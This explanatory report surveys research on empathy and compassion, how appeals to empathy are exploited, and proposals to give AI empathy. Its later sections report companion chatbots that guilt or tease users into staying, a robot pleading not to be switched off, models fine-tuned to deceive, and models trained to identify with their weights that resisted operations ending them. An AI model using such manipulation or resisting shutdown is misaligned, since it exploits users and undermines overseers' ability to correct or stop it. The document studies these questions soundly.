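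Singer, Olga Klimecki and their colleagues then tried this with beginners, in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014). According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, 25 women took a six-hour course in empathy and later one in compassion, and practised at home after each. Another 28 learned memory techniques. All watched videos of people suffering. After the empathy course, the women felt worse during the videos, and their insula and midcingulate responded more. After the compassion course, their negative feelings fell back and their positive feelings increased. Activity also rose in a separate set of regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex.

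This is the best-known evidence for Bloom's distinction, but it has serious gaps. The researchers did not randomly assign the women to the two groups, and women who practised more did not show larger effects. Everyone who took both courses took them in the same order, so the compassion course may have worked only because the women had first learned to share other people's pain. An earlier experiment helps with this last problem. *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (Klimecki-Lenz, 2013) compared compassion training with memory training and found that compassion training produced activity in much the same reward-related regions as in the later study.

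The brain activity cannot show that the women felt compassion, though, because Hein's study of football fans linked activity in one of the same regions, the ventral striatum, to pleasure at a rival's pain. The interpretation depends on what participants say they feel, and people who have just spent a day learning to feel warmth may report it because they think they should.

*Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that deals with this better. Each of the 57 participants followed a four-week meditation programme on a phone, took a placebo they believed was a compassion-enhancing hormone, or became more familiar with people who were suffering. Ashar (2016), using the same two comparison conditions, found that familiarity alone made the main outcomes worse and that the placebo had no significant effect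 on them, so expecting to become more compassionate doesn't seem to be enough.

The largest of these training studies is the ReSource project, in which Singer's group followed 332 people with no experience of meditation. The training lasted nine months, with three-month modules on attention, care and compassion, and perspective-taking. Compassion improved most after the care module, which was also the only one to increase altruistic behaviour. Skill at working out what others think improved most after the perspective-taking module. So people can get better at caring without getting much better at working out what others think, and vice versa.

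Bloom's argument depends on a different separation, between caring and sharing feelings, and the project gives it less support. The care module changed parts of the brain that Singer considers important for both empathy and compassion. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports a trial of app-based training that didn't clearly separate the two either. Compassion for others rose by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, but the training also affected measures of empathy.

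Singer also thinks that when untrained people see suffering, they typically respond first with empathy and then with compassion. Only experts like Ricard can go straight to compassion. On this view, David will probably share some of Maria's hurt before he feels concern for her, even if he has read Bloom, but he can learn not to get stuck in her hurt. Singer argues that the exhaustion of nurses and carers is wrongly called "compassion fatigue", because it comes from taking on other people's distress, and compassion protects against it.

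### Separate scores

Jordan, Amir and Bloom (2016), in *Are empathy and concern psychologically distinct?*, wrote a questionnaire called the Empathy Index to measure how much people feel what they believe others feel. They compared it with a measure of concern and with cooperative and altruistic behaviour. Factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, put empathy and concern in separate groups, and only concern predicted helpful behaviour.

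Bloom would expect this, but two traits can be distinct even if nobody has one without the other, as with height and weight. The index may also mix different tendencies, as Murphy, Costello and Lilienfeld (2018) argue in *Is Empathic Contagion Helpful or Harmful?*. If some items measure a habit of catching any mood in the room and others measure real sorrow at a friend's loss, the total score could obscure the fact that one kind of empathy is useful and the other isn't.

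### Psychopathy and autism

A more direct test would be to find people who have either concern for others or shared feeling, but not both. Psychopathy is the usual example. According to Singer, psychopaths can work out what others think and feel about as well as anyone, but are less inclined to share those feelings. Like Bloom's torturer, they can see that someone is frightened and exploit it. But psychopaths are low in both concern and shared feeling, so studying them can't show whether one needs the other.

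Psychopathic offenders may be able to share feelings when asked. O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, cite an experiment in which psychopathic offenders' insula responses to others were weak at first but nearly indistinguishable from other people's after instructions to empathise. If those responses reflect shared feeling, being able to share a feeling does not make someone care.

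The philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopathy with autism in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). Many autistic people find it hard to imagine how things look to somebody else, and they may hurt someone without realising it. But many are upset when they find out, and try conscientiously to treat people well. Psychopaths read others more easily but don't try to treat them well. Kennett concludes that moral concern does not depend on being good at taking other people's perspectives, and that a commitment to acting for good reasons matters more.

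Her argument counts against anyone who bases morality on perspective-taking. It helps Bloom less, because the difficulty she describes is with *cognitive* empathy, which he wants to keep. In the research Singer reviews, autistic people show no lack of affective empathy once researchers account for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings that some autistic people also have. So autistic people who care about others may well share others' feelings too, once they know what those feelings are. The same finding weakens Prinz's suggestion that some autistic people acquired a moral sense without having much empathy.

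Neither comparison supplies the case that would decide the matter:

| | Working out what others feel | Sharing it | Caring about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Mostly intact | Reduced | Reduced |
| Autism (on average) | Often harder | Mostly intact, allowing for alexithymia | Present |
| The case Bloom needs | Either | Low | High |

Bloom argues that low empathy does not predict aggression, and research may support him. In *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014), Vachon, Lynam and Johnson pooled studies of students, criminals and other adults and found only a weak link between the two.

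But this doesn't favour concern over shared feeling, because common empathy questionnaires, including the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, ask about both. *The relation between empathy and offending*, by van Langen, Wissink and colleagues, separated cognitive from affective empathy. It pooled 38 studies with 6,631 people and found that offenders differed from non-offenders more in cognitive empathy (0.43 standard deviations) than in affective empathy (0.19), which is not what the example of the charming psychopath would suggest. The size and even the direction of the difference depended on factors such as participants' age and the questionnaire used. Most offenders are not psychopaths, and some may commit crimes partly because they misread people.

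### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Fewer than 350 Americans a year give a kidney to a stranger. These donors have surgery for someone they may never meet, which is strong evidence that they care about strangers. Bloom's view would fit best if they were compassionate but not especially prone to sharing other people's feelings.

*Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress*, a 2018 study by Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, got a different result when it compared brain scans of 25 donors and 27 similar people who had not donated. Participants watched live video of a stranger's hand while a device pressed painfully on her thumbnail, and later felt the same kind of pressure themselves. Tones warned them when pain might be coming, so the researchers could study fear as well. In the anterior insula, the donors' responses to the stranger's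 pain and fear overlapped more with their responses to their own than the non-donors' did.

Overlap in a region doesn't mean the same pattern of activity occurs there, so O'Connell and colleagues reanalysed the scans. They trained a computer program to tell from participants' brain activity whether they were in pain, then tested whether it could also tell when they were watching the stranger in pain. In the right anterior insula and two other regions, this worked better for donors than for the other participants. The reanalysis answers an objection to the first study, but it uses the same 52 people, so it is not an independent replication.

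Participants had also watched the stranger a second time, after the researchers asked them to imagine her feelings, using an instruction adapted from one of Batson's. This time, the researchers no longer found a reliable difference between donors and others in their responses to pain, though a difference for fear remained. Perhaps most people could respond to a stranger's pain much as donors do, but don't unless asked. However, the instruction always came second, so the order could have affected the result.

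These studies make it hard to claim that great altruists care without sharing feelings, but they do not show that sharing feelings led anyone to donate. The donors were scanned after surgery, and the insula responds to many things that seem important, so their insula activity may only mean that they paid more attention to the stranger because she mattered more to them.

In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) compared 207 ordinary adults with 347 people who had made a rare sacrifice for others. These included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, as well as heroic rescuers, aid workers and other donors. The altruists differed most clearly in that they were less willing to exploit people for gain, they were less prone to personal distress in emergencies, and their generosity declined less with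 social distance.

To measure this fall, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them and choose how much money they would give up for people at various places on it. The usual formula is

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

where N is the recipient's place on the list, v is what the participant would give up for that person, V₀ is the amount before any discount for distance, and k is how steeply generosity falls. Suppose V₀ is £80. Someone with a k of 0.05 gives up £40 for the 20th person and only £13.33 for the 100th. Someone with a k of 0.01 still gives up £40 for the 100th. The invented figures match a real comparison of 21 kidney donors with 39 other people, described by Georgetown University (2017), in which donors sacrificed as much for the 100th person as others did for the 20th.

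Kalenscher (2017) points out that donors placed strangers at practically the same social distance as other people did, so they aren't mistaking strangers for friends. This is a problem for Cialdini's oneness account, which predicts that donors feel closer to strangers than other people do. The overlap in donors' insulas is a similarity between two brain responses and doesn't mean that they confuse themselves with the person in pain.

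Donors also don't seem to be overcoming selfish impulses by effort. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023), in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, found no sign of this when they scanned donors and other people during the same kind of task. The groups differed in regions that track how much an outcome is worth to someone, including the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes a similar result in ordinary people who could earn money by giving shocks. Those with a weaker brain response to the money were more reluctant to profit from another's pain, but their response to the pain itself did not predict this reluctance.

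So valuing someone's welfare may explain altruism better than sharing their pain does. But the questionnaire evidence doesn't fit neatly with either Bloom's view or his critics', because Rhoads's altruists did not report unusually high empathy or empathic concern, while Law and colleagues found that their organ donors were unusually empathic. Modesty may explain some of this inconsistency. Donors often tell interviewers that they are nothing special, and in the scanner study they rated the stranger's pain no higher than other people did, even though their brains responded differently.

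Moral beliefs may matter too. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, found that 61 donors endorsed helping everyone impartially more strongly than 58 other people did. Someone who already believes that a stranger's life counts as much as a friend's may come to respond to the stranger's pain because of that belief, in which case concern would lead to shared feeling rather than result from it.

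### How much separation does Bloom need?

Bloom could be right even if everyone has shared feelings at some point. Children may have to do so to learn to care, as Hoffman thinks, but adults could still rely on concern alone when they decide whom to help. The training studies give this some support, since people can at least learn to feel less distress and more warmth towards the same suffering. The altruists' low personal distress is also consistent with it. David could notice Maria's fear, feel a little of it, and then think calmly about her severance papers.

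Nobody has yet found a group with very little shared feeling and a great deal of concern for others. The effective altruists in Law's 2026 study may come closest, because they stood out for their reasoning while their empathy was ordinary. However, they may still need that empathy to care at all.

Even if empathy and compassion were completely separate, that would not show that compassion is fairer. Compassion would also have to extend to people for whom we feel little empathy, and Rhoads and O'Connell's experiment is one of the few to have tested this. They randomly assigned 25 ordinary adults to practise loving-kindness meditation, in which people wish others well, and then measured their generosity to people at different social distances. The training did not make participants more generous, and they only found the choices harder. A sample of 25 could easily miss a small improvement, but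 there is little evidence so far that practising compassion makes people value strangers as kidney donors do.

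## How appeals to empathy are used to exploit people

Whether David shares Maria's fear (affective empathy) or calmly wishes her well (compassion), he is responding to what he believes about her, so anyone who can shape that belief can exploit either response. Suppose a stranger who has read about Maria online texts David from a new number. The text says Maria has lost her phone, her landlord is about to change the locks, and she needs £600 by five o'clock. The story is plausible because Maria did lose her job, and David sends the money.

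David's motive may have been altruistic in Batson's sense. But a stranger chose whose trouble he saw, and he felt for her before he checked whether the story was true or where the money would go. Honest appeals also focus on one person and arouse feeling, so this alone doesn't make an appeal exploitative. A better test is whether he would still help if he knew what the sender had left out. If the text really had come from Maria, a phone call would only have made him more willing to pay.

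### A witness from Kuwait

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl who gave only her first name, Nayirah, spoke to a human rights caucus of the US Congress. She said she had volunteered in a Kuwaiti hospital and seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them "on the cold floor to die". President George H. W. Bush repeated the story at least ten times in the following weeks, and seven senators cited it in speeches supporting the use of force.

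The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had organised the Kuwaiti side of the hearing. According to Human Rights Watch's *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992), the firm earned $5.6 million between August and December from a lobbying group that the Kuwaiti government funded almost entirely. The firm's focus groups had shown that accounts of atrocities, especially the incubator story, were the most effective way to win Americans' support.

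Iraq kept independent investigators out of Kuwait, so nobody could inspect the hospitals. Even experienced organisations believed the story. In December, the Los Angeles Times' *Rights Group Tells of Iraqi Torture, Baby Deaths* (1990) reported Amnesty International's charge that some 300 premature babies had died this way. A Kuwaiti orthodontist who called himself a surgeon told the UN Security Council that he had supervised the burial of 120 newborns. He later admitted that he didn't know where the babies had come from.

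After the war, Human Rights Watch investigators visited the hospitals, read the cemetery records and found no evidence for the story. One day's burial list included thirty infants, but nineteen of them had died before the invasion. Amnesty also found no reliable evidence. In January 1992, Americans learned that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. She later told investigators hired by Kuwait that she had stopped by the hospital for only a few minutes and had seen one baby outside an incubator, for no more than a moment.

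Although Congress could not have checked what happened at the hospital in 1990, it could have checked who the witness was. One of the caucus's chairmen knew her identity and kept it secret at her father's request, supposedly to protect her family.

It is hard to know how much the testimony influenced the decision to go to war, since there were many other reasons to oppose the invasion. The story also stirred anger as well as sympathy. Human Rights Watch calls it "a perfect vehicle for enraging Western public opinion". This is a problem for Prinz's proposal to rely on outrage instead of empathy, because a false story can make people angry as easily as it can make them sad.

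The deception also harmed the real victims. Iraqi forces killed hundreds of people in Kuwait and detained more than ten thousand, and the incubator story drew attention away from these victims. Human Rights Watch recalls that false reports of German soldiers bayoneting Belgian babies in the First World War later made people doubt reports of the Nazi death camps.

### A relative or lover in trouble

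Fraudsters use the same method on one person at a time. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that it had received more than a million complaints about imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, up by nearly 20%. Not all of these scams exploit empathy. Many of the messages were about unpaid road tolls and relied on the fear of a fine.

Romance scams are a more relevant example. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026), citing FTC data, counts 55,604 reports and $1.162 billion in losses in the first nine months of 2025. The median loss was about $2,050, but the average was roughly $34,000 per person who lost money, so a minority must have lost very large sums. Losses for the whole year were 22% higher than in 2024, according to an FTC alert reprinted by Hays Post (2026). An FTC official says in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams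 in 2025, FTC says* that many victims never report a fraud, so the real figures are probably higher.

Batson and Shaw argue that attachment strengthens concern, which helps explain why romance scams can be so costly. A romance scammer spends weeks or months building the attachment and only then invents a hospital bill. After the first payment, the victim also has a reason not to check the story, because she might find out that the person she loves doesn't exist.

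A fraudster who poses as a woman's grandson doesn't need to build an attachment, because she already loves her grandson, but he does need to sound like him. AI can now clone a voice from a recording, and Techlicious cites FBI data showing that victims lost more than $5 million in 2025 to distress calls that used cloned voices. Romance scams cause much larger losses, though the figure for distress calls may be too low because some victims may never realise that the voice was artificial.

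### Where charity appeals cross the line

When a charity's appeal shows a hungry child, the child and the need are usually real. Critics object that the charity picks the most pitiful picture and leaves out the causes of the hunger, the work the child's parents are doing and what a donation will achieve. The child may also have had no say in being shown to strangers while she was suffering. Fundraisers can reply that every appeal has to leave something out, and that a page of statistics would raise less money to feed children.

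Large replications of research on the identifiable victim effect found that describing one victim hardly raises donations. If a sad photograph adds little, a charity has less excuse for misleading people with it. A reasonable test is whether donors would feel cheated if they learned how the charity had put the appeal together. Most would accept that it chose a good photograph, but they would probably object if it implied that their money would go to the girl in the picture when it was going to pay for a regional office.

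### Companion apps that make it hard to leave

Companion apps such as Replika offer users an artificial friend or partner to chat with. Many earn more from advertising or subscriptions when people stay longer, so their makers have a commercial reason to discourage people from leaving. Users often say goodbye before they go, as they would to a friend. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how the apps respond to these goodbyes.

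Researchers collected 200 replies from each of six chatbot apps to a goodbye sent after four exchanges of small talk. They classed a reply as manipulative if it used one of six tactics, such as guilt or pretending not to have noticed the goodbye. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

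Another language model wrote the users' side of the conversations, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The audit also doesn't show that anyone designed the replies to keep users online. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a possessive fictional boyfriend may beg people to stay because somebody wrote him that way. The effect on users could be the same either way.

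To measure that effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then choose a farewell message. Jessie's reply was either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. These are the averages:

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
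|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that there was "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| A pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea that Jessie needed the user and existed only for her or him | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

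All five messages kept people in the chat longer than the plain goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found that engagement increased by up to 14 times, though this amounted to less than a minute and a half. The plea, the message most clearly meant to arouse guilt, had the smallest effect, and participants' ratings of guilt did not explain why people stayed. The hint worked by making people curious. Some of the extra messages came from people who were angry and stayed to tell the bot off.

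The best-known study of emotional manipulation by companion apps is only weak evidence that they exploit empathy. But its participants had talked to the companion, Jessie, for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year might feel very guilty about leaving it, and the study did not test this. In a follow-up, the hint was no more effective after a 15-minute conversation than after a five-minute one, but the follow-up did not test the plea.

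People also kept talking out of politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 43% of participants answered politely, and three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. One reassured the bot that it had "been more than enough".

Bad publicity might discourage apps from using guilt, but it probably wouldn't discourage them from using the hint, which is the more effective tactic. When another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, their intention to stop using the app averaged 70 out of 100 after the guilt-inducing plea, 46 after a neutral goodbye and 43 after the hint.

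### Machines that plead

People can also feel sorry for a machine they have only just met. In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues published an experiment in which students worked with a small humanoid robot and could then switch it off. For about half of them, the researchers had programmed the robot to beg them not to and say it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 students who heard this, 13 left the robot on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as students who heard no plea. Pity was only one of the reasons students gave, and others said they were surprised or worried about doing something wrong.

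*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar response to chatbots, which have no body. Its 244 participants labelled pictures with a chatbot that got the first twelve right and the last eight wrong. The chatbot then apologised and blamed dust, bad cooling and long hours. Some participants got this explanation in flat, factual language, and others got it with expressions of sadness and self-blame.

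The emotional version raised participants' ratings of six feelings, including "sympathetic" and "tender", from 3.26 to 4.77 out of 7. Li and colleagues call this affective empathy, but Batson uses the same six words to measure empathic concern. Participants also wrote more comforting messages, and their willingness to help the chatbot rose from 3.76 to 4.11 out of 5.

The researchers conclude that empathy led people to help. However, participants rated their feelings after the conversation, so those who had been kind to the chatbot may have inferred that they felt sorry for it. People also have little to comfort when a chatbot expresses no sadness, and nobody had to give up anything to help. The study does show that knowing a chatbot is an AI gives people little protection, because the researchers had told everyone that they were talking to one.

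Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI warned in August 2025 that companies would soon be able to build what he called "seemingly conscious AI", with all the outward signs of an inner life. He thinks there is no evidence that today's systems are conscious, but he worries that many people will believe they are and will campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wants companies to avoid designing AI that claims to have feelings or to suffer.

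If an AI system turned out to suffer, ignoring its pleas would be cruel, and training it never to complain would hide the problem. But a plea is poor evidence of suffering when the company that sells the system can write the plea itself, as Horstmann wrote the robot's.

### Did emotion raise the money?

Fundraising is a natural test of whether AI can exploit empathy for profit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave participants a £1 bonus and had them chat by text about Save the Children with either Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. Those who talked to a canvasser donated about 7p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI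 donated about 21p more.

The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what a donation achieves rather than tell moving stories. Participants still rated it above the canvassers on arousing emotion, and on the six other ways of persuading people that the study asked about. The gaps were largest for helping them plan to give, building their commitment and explaining the impact of a gift. As Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, people who have been persuaded may simply rate everything about the conversation more highly.

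Emotion was therefore probably not the main cause, but the experiment can't rule it out, because a fact about what £1 does for a sick child can also be moving. A clearer test would have given another group the same model with instructions to appeal to their feelings. The canvassers were also typing, and much of their skill may depend on talking to people face to face. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

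In the same team's experiments on political opinions, persuasion depended mainly on how many factual claims the speaker made, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect the speaker of making things up when more of the claims were false. Someone who has learned to distrust emotional stories could still be persuaded by a long list of invented facts.

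### What the law forbids

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The Act would seem to prohibit using a cloned voice to trick a widow out of her savings. It probably would not prohibit a companion app from keeping someone talking for another minute, unless a regulator could show that many such extra minutes had together caused significant harm.

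New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. California's, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections for children. Neither law bans apps from making adults feel guilty about leaving. The reminders may not help much either, since the people who comforted Li's chatbot already knew it was a chatbot.

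China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the date approached. In a draft published in December 2025, Chinese regulators addressed the problem De Freitas found by telling providers of emotional companionship not to obstruct users who want to leave, and to stop promptly when a user asks.

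A rule like this is easier to enforce than a general ban on manipulation. Regulators could repeat De Freitas's audit by sending each app a few hundred goodbyes and reading the replies. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

### Checking without caring less

The simplest defence, distrusting anything that makes you feel sorry for someone, would have protected David from the false text, but it would also have made him ignore Maria if she really had been locked out. Warnings about empathy can likewise make people less willing to help someone in real need, as the lesson that made people give less to Rokia did.

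It is better to check the story than to suppress the feeling. The FTC tells people who get a text about an unpaid toll to contact the agency on a number they know is real, and the same advice works for messages that claim to come from a relative. David can ring Maria's old number, or ask the sender something a stranger couldn't look up. He can do this while still worried, and his worry is a good reason to make sure the money reaches her. Fraudsters invent deadlines to prevent this kind of check, so a demand to pay immediately and tell nobody should make him suspicious.

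Donors can check charities in advance. Someone who decides in January how much to give, and to which charities, doesn't have to judge every photograph she is sent. She can leave part of the money unassigned for emergencies, so a new disaster can still move her to give.

Checking a story is harder when the only witnesses come from one side of a war. Even then, people can ask who is paying for a witness to appear. They can also support aid for refugees on weaker evidence than they would want before supporting an invasion, because blankets and food will still have helped somebody if the story turns out to be false.

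Researchers would need to test these habits on true appeals as well as false ones, because if they measured only how many people refused to pay a fraudster, they would count callous refusals as successes.

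## Proposals to make AI safer by giving it empathy

The stranger who texted David knew what would move him and didn't care what happened to him afterwards. Some researchers worry that AI systems will be like that stranger. A language model can often detect that a user is frightened and respond appropriately, but this cognitive empathy gives it no reason to treat the user well. These researchers want to give AI systems such a reason.

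Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, argues that rules alone may not constrain a very capable system, because it could pretend to follow them while pursuing something harmful. A system motivated to avoid hurting people would have less reason to pretend.

### Would a machine without consciousness be a sociopath?

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, thinks AI needs consciousness, in a fairly modest sense, to have empathy. In *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017), he proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it does of the position of its limbs, and that this model is why people say they are aware of things. People also use this kind of model to understand each other. To predict whether Maria will be angry about a remark, David has to assume that she was aware of it. Graziano calls this ability the root of empathy. He thinks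 human sociopaths can apply it to themselves but not automatically to other people, whom they treat as mechanical objects. He thinks a computer that could not attribute awareness to anyone would also be a sociopath, so he wants engineers to build machines that attribute it both to themselves and to people.

Michael Graziano has kept to this view as chatbots have improved. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay that Futurism quotes, he warned that a sociopathic machine making consequential decisions would be "powerfully dangerous". According to PRISM's summary of a later interview, he thinks today's language models have some pieces of consciousness but lack the stable, automatic self-model that people have. He considers conscious AI safer than AI without consciousness.

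The weak step in Graziano's argument is the one from perceiving a mind to caring about it. The psychopaths in Singer's review read other people well, though Graziano can reply that they know others' minds only intellectually. But a salesman may be vividly aware that his customer is conscious and still overcharge her, so a machine would need more than awareness of people's minds to treat them well.

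Training may also affect a machine's behaviour more than consciousness does. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes language models that researchers fine-tuned (trained further) towards narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In one test, these models told more deceptive lies than the originals (an average score of 1.44, compared with 1.03). Nobody has suggested that the training made the models less conscious, so at least some of a model's antisocial behaviour must have a cause other than a lack of consciousness.

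### Giving a machine something to lose

"Preventing antisocial robots", a 2023 paper by Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, also warns of sociopathic machines, but attributes the danger to a lack of affect. It criticises work on artificial empathy for concentrating on recognising and displaying emotions. It proposes making machines vulnerable, so that a machine has a condition of its own to maintain and can register harm to others as bad. Two of those colleagues, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, had argued for part of this in 2019. In Wyrick's summary of their view, a machine that has to keep a "virtual body" within a safe range gains a kind of vulnerability and self-preservation, and might come to respond with empathy.

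Adding self-preservation to a machine is an odd way to make it safer, because anyone who wants to shut down or retrain a system with something to lose is a threat to it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to worry. Researchers trained language models to identify with different things, such as a goal or their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The training material contained no preferences or actions, yet models that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end them, compared with 8 points for models that identified with a goal.

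The models did not become more resistant to change in general, and often became more willing to approve changes to things they did not identify with. So the danger depends on what a machine takes itself to be. The technologist Randima Fernando is more pessimistic, arguing in the opinion piece *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* (2026) that strengthening a model's sense of self is likely to make deception worse. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that their machines would also care about others, but engineers would then have to ensure that this care outweighed self-preservation whenever the two conflicted.

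Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, want to build in care more directly. LeCun has proposed systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. He wants these guardrails to include empathy and submission to humans, and compares them to the drives of animals. In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people will not be able to keep machines submissive once the machines are more intelligent than people. He suggested giving them "maternal instincts", because a baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea.

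The comparison with mothers fits Batson's view that concern for strangers grew out of parental care. But parental care has faults: parents favour their own children over other people's, sometimes unfairly, and overrule their children when they think they know better. A machine that cared about everyone equally and respected their choices would not be much like a mother. Hinton also admitted that he didn't know how to build maternal instincts into a machine. LeCun's guardrail has the same problem, since somebody still has to define "empathy" in a form a computer can use.

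### Two agents and one food supply

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a simulation of very simple agents. It was modelled on an experiment in which a capuchin monkey with food shared it through a mesh with a monkey that had none. *Homeostasis* is the way a living thing keeps its internal condition within a healthy range. In the simulation, each agent's condition was its energy, which was either high or low. Only one agent, the possessor, could reach the food. At each step it either ate, which made its own energy high, or passed the food, which made its partner's energy high. An agent that got no food at a given step had a 10% chance of dropping from high to low, where it stayed until it was fed. If either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row, the run ended.

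The possessor learned by trial and error to earn as much reward as it could. Its reward depended on its *drive*, D, a measure of how far it was from the condition it should be in:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. The drive was −ln P, where P was 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low energy, so D was about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one. To couple the agents, Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to the possessor's:

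D = D of possessor + w × D of partner

They set w, the weight on the partner, at 0.5. Suppose that the partner is hungry, the possessor is not, and β is 1. Without coupling, the possessor earns nothing by eating, because it is already fed. If it passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of going hungry, which would raise its drive by 2.94, so it loses 0.29 on average. With coupling, passing the food also removes half of the partner's drive, worth 1.47, so the possessor gains 1.18 on average. These are the immediate rewards:

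| Who is hungry | Coupling | Reward for eating | Average reward for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the partner | None | 0 | −0.29 |
| Only the partner | w = 0.5 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Both | None | 2.94 | 0 |
| Both | w = 0.5 | 2.94 | 1.47 |

When only the partner is hungry, the possessor does better to pass the food if w is above 0.1, which is the possessor's own risk of going hungry. When both are hungry, the possessor does better to feed itself first unless w is above 1. A parent who gives a child the last of the food is acting as if w were above 1.

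Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. The first had no access to its partner's state. The second could observe that state but was not coupled to it, which they call cognitive empathy. Neither learned to share, and their runs stayed short. The third was coupled to its partner's state but could not observe it, which they call affective empathy. It kept both agents fed by passing food very often, whether or not the partner needed any. The fourth was coupled to the state and could observe it, and it passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry. The results were similar in two larger environments. In one, both agents moved around a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other brought it food.

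The finding that observation wasn't enough follows from the reward formula, so it isn't a discovery about empathy. Without coupling, the reward contains nothing about the partner, and Yoshida and Man work out in advance that eating is then always the possessor's best choice. The experiment does clearly illustrate the step missing from Graziano's argument, since an agent can have perfect information about another's need and no reason to act on it.

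In these runs, the possessor was given its partner's energy level directly. A robot would have to infer it, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an expression, five numbers calculated from its energy by a fixed formula that was the same for both. The possessor learned to read its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's. In an environment like a short corridor, both agents lasted about 2,800 steps when the possessor was coupled and could also observe the inferred state, compared with about 350 when it could only observe. Coupled agents also did fairly well there without being trained to read expressions, which the researchers can't fully explain.

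The method works because both agents show hunger in the same way. A robot with a low battery doesn't look like a hungry child, so it could not learn to recognize the child's hunger by studying itself.

### Could the agent look away?

Yoshida and Man begin their paper by discussing personal distress, which fairly describes what they built. That distress is also the main worry about their approach, because distressed people in Batson's experiments helped less when they could easily leave.

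Yoshida and Man gave the possessor no way to shut out its partner's state, so every run resembled Batson's difficult-escape condition, in which both egoists and altruists help. Suppose the possessor could also close a door, and a partner behind the door added nothing to its drive. With the partner hungry and the possessor fed, closing the door would earn about 1.20 on average and passing the food would earn 1.18, allowing for the same risk of going hungry. The difference is tiny, but the door would stay closed, while a partner who had eaten would get hungry again. An agent built only on this formula would probably learn to close the door.

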